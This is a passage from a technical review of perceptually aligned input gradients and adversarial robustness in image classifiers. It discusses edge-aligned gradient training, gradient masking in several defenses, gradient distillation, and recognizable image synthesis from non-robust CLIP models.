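Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a target that requires neither a generative model nor examples of other classes. For each ImageNet photograph, they computed an edge map that is large wherever brightness changes quickly:

$$e(x) = |G_u * x|^2 + |G_v * x|^2$$

Here $G_u * x$ and $G_v * x$ are the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a slightly blurred copy of the image. During training, they sampled a class from the network's predicted probabilities and used a cosine loss to align the gradient of that class's logit with the edge map.

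A transformer trained this way had 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 4 of 255 levels. After ordinary training, the same transformer had 0% accuracy under attack. On full-size photographs, training with the edge target gave about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, without using any perturbed images.

An image's edge map is the same for every class, so it contains no information about how to turn a dog into a cat. If every logit gradient lay exactly along the edge map, the differences between the gradients would too, and a small change to the image could affect the prediction only by strengthening or weakening outlines. This suggests that gradients that trace edges can give a classifier some robustness, even if following them can't make the image look like another class.

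But closer alignment with edges didn't mean greater robustness. The correlation between saliency and edge strength was 0.61 for the edge-trained transformer and 0.56 for both the adversarially trained one and the one trained with a gradient-norm penalty, though those two were much more robust. Penalizing the gradient's norm therefore improved robustness more than aligning the gradient with edges did.

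Gradient length also differs greatly between ordinary and robust networks. The sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient averaged 3,892 for an ordinary transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Ganz and colleagues wrote that earlier work on penalizing gradient length (the gradient norm) neither promoted nor showed aligned gradients. However, the edge correlation shows that such a penalty can produce gradients that trace edges as closely as those from adversarial training.

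Shaping a network's gradients at the training images is likely to work better if the gradients can't change abruptly nearby. This may be why the gradient-norm penalty needed smooth units to make a ResNet-50 robust. Adversarial training, which trains on nearby images directly, worked almost as well with ReLU units (31.6% accuracy under AutoAttack) as with smooth ones (32.6%).

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

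Several defenses shaped input gradients before the work of Ganz and colleagues. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the length of the gradients, while others tried to control how the gradients looked. Training gradients to look a certain way is risky because it can lead to gradient masking.

Jacobian adversarially regularized networks seem to have had this problem. The method trains a discriminator to distinguish photographs from the classifier's loss gradients, which first pass through a small network, and trains the classifier to fool it. Sarkar and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for a version that also used single-step adversarial training. Its accuracy was 67.2% under a single gradient step, 15.5% under 20 steps of PGD, and 0.26% under AutoAttack.

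*DeepDefense* trains a network so that its loss gradient points along the image, and does the same for the features in its first few layers. On CIFAR-10 it reported these accuracies, measured on images that all the compared networks classified correctly before the attack:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Gradient along the image | Gradient along the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 24.6% | 74.6% | 62.4% |
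| Square Attack | 27.9% | 57.3% | 45.1% |
| Targeted, automatic step size | 28.0% | 19.4% | 15.4% |

If the loss gradient points along the image, the attack's first steps mostly change the contrast, which rarely changes the class. A targeted attack can use a different loss, whose gradient the training did not constrain in the same way. The large drop in accuracy under this attack suggests that the trained gradient mostly steered PGD in ineffective directions. The published AutoAttack results can't confirm this, because they report 86% accuracy even for the undefended network, while one of the targeted attacks reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

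The method of Ganz and colleagues may avoid this problem because it gives every class its own direction. It therefore constrains the differences between logits, which targeted attacks use, rather than only the combined loss gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also aligned the logit gradients of individual classes, and did not get good results from aligning the loss gradient with edges instead.

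Another approach copies gradients from a robust network. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) used input gradients to transfer robustness from a teacher to a student. Sarkar and colleagues developed this idea in two phases:

1. Train the student to classify images and to match the saliency maps of an adversarially trained teacher. A discriminator compares the general appearance of the maps, and a second term penalizes the squared distance between them.
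2. Keep only the teacher's most salient pixels, starting with the top 90% and ending with the top 50%, and train the student's loss gradient to match this reduced map.

On CIFAR-10, their student had 90.6% accuracy on clean images and 54.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.3% and 44.0% for standard adversarial training. Removing the squared-distance term lowered accuracy under PGD from 59.6% to 41.4%, while removing the discriminator lowered it only to 54.8%. The squared distance depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction, so much of a copied gradient's effect may come from its length.

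The teacher's robustness also mattered. When the teacher was adversarially trained on Tiny ImageNet and then trained normally on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy under PGD was only 46.6%. These experiments show that gradients can transfer robustness from one network to another, but they can't show that the gradients are effective because they look meaningful.

### Aligned gradients after weak training

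If people could recognize robustness from gradients, networks with similar-looking gradients should be similarly robust. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found otherwise. They adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several $\ell_\infty$ radii and tested it with 10 steps of PGD:

| Training radius | Clean | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
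|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients aligned well with the images even at the smallest training radius. Perturbations of up to 32 levels turned a cat into a dog and a truck into a car, while the ordinary network's images only became noisy. But at the standard test radius of 8/255, the weakly trained network was less than a tenth as accurate as the strongly trained one. A stronger attack than 10-step PGD would probably have lowered all these accuracies.

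This is a counterexample to the claim that aligned gradients guarantee high robustness, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that they come with some robustness. Under the attack of 4/255, the weakly trained network classified about a third of the images correctly, and the ordinary network almost none. The appearance of the gradients apparently distinguishes networks with some robust training from those with none, but it is a poor guide to how large a perturbation they can withstand.

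Some benefits of robust features also appeared at small training radii. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. Accuracy was 54.0% with ordinary training, 76.0% with a training radius of 1/255, 77.3% with 4/255 and 69.3% with 8/255. The peak at an intermediate radius resembles the one that Srinivas and colleagues found when they compared gradients with the score.

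More recent evidence also suggests that aligned gradients and robustness are loosely connected. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that follow a classifier's gradient to recover information about its training images. It reports that the gradients used in these attacks generally have more recognizable structure when the classifier is more robust, and it cites Ganz and colleagues for the reverse effect, that training for aligned gradients makes a classifier more robust. If both effects hold, training for aligned gradients could make a classifier harder to fool but make private information easier to extract from it.

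The relationship between alignment and robustness is much weaker far from photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares the main directions in which natural images vary with those of images that a network classifies with high confidence. The overlap was about chance level for ordinary networks. It rose slightly with robustness but stayed close to chance even for the most robust networks. The searches for these high-confidence images started from random noise, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that robust networks have clear gradients at photographs.

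### Recognizable pictures from fragile networks

A network can also draw without being robust, if the drawing method changes its gradient first. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated pictures from written descriptions with ordinary CLIP models, which small perturbations easily fool. They wrote the picture as a sum of components at many resolutions,

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\right),$$

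where $P_r$ has $r$ by $r$ pixels and $r$ runs from 1 to 224. They then adjusted all the components at once to make the picture match the description. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the picture with random shifts and noise, and over three CLIP models.

Splitting the picture this way acts like a filter that favours broad shapes over fine detail. For example, a row of four pixels can be split into components of one, two and four pixels, each enlarged to the full row by repeating values. If the gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, the four-pixel component changes each pixel by 1, the two-pixel component by 2 and the one-pixel component by 4, for a total of 7. If the gradient is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the one-pixel and two-pixel components do not change, so the total change to each pixel has size 1.

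When Fort and Whitaker followed only the gradient with respect to the pixels, they got the usual noise-like pattern. Adding random variations and several models produced some structure but no coherent picture. When they also used different resolutions, the pictures became recognizable, and their mix of coarse and fine detail resembled that of natural images.

The original CLIP models still lack perceptually aligned gradients by the usual test, since following the plain gradient produces only noise. The experiment therefore doesn't strictly contradict the idea that alignment brings robustness, but it shows that recognizable pictures are poor evidence of robustness when the method that makes them filters or averages the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues had also recovered useful information from ordinary gradients with a low-pass filter.

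The same caution applies to classifiers that do the averaging internally. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can interpret. To support this, they built a classifier that receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It combines predictions from several of its layers using a rule that limits the influence of any single overconfident prediction.

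They reported that, without adversarial training, the classifier reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 8 of 255 levels. Attacks on the classifier also produced recognizable features of the target classes. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found the classifier far less robust than these figures suggested. The recognizable features may have come from the classifier's design, since following its gradient automatically combines information from several resolutions and random variations, much as Fort and Whitaker did with fragile CLIP models.
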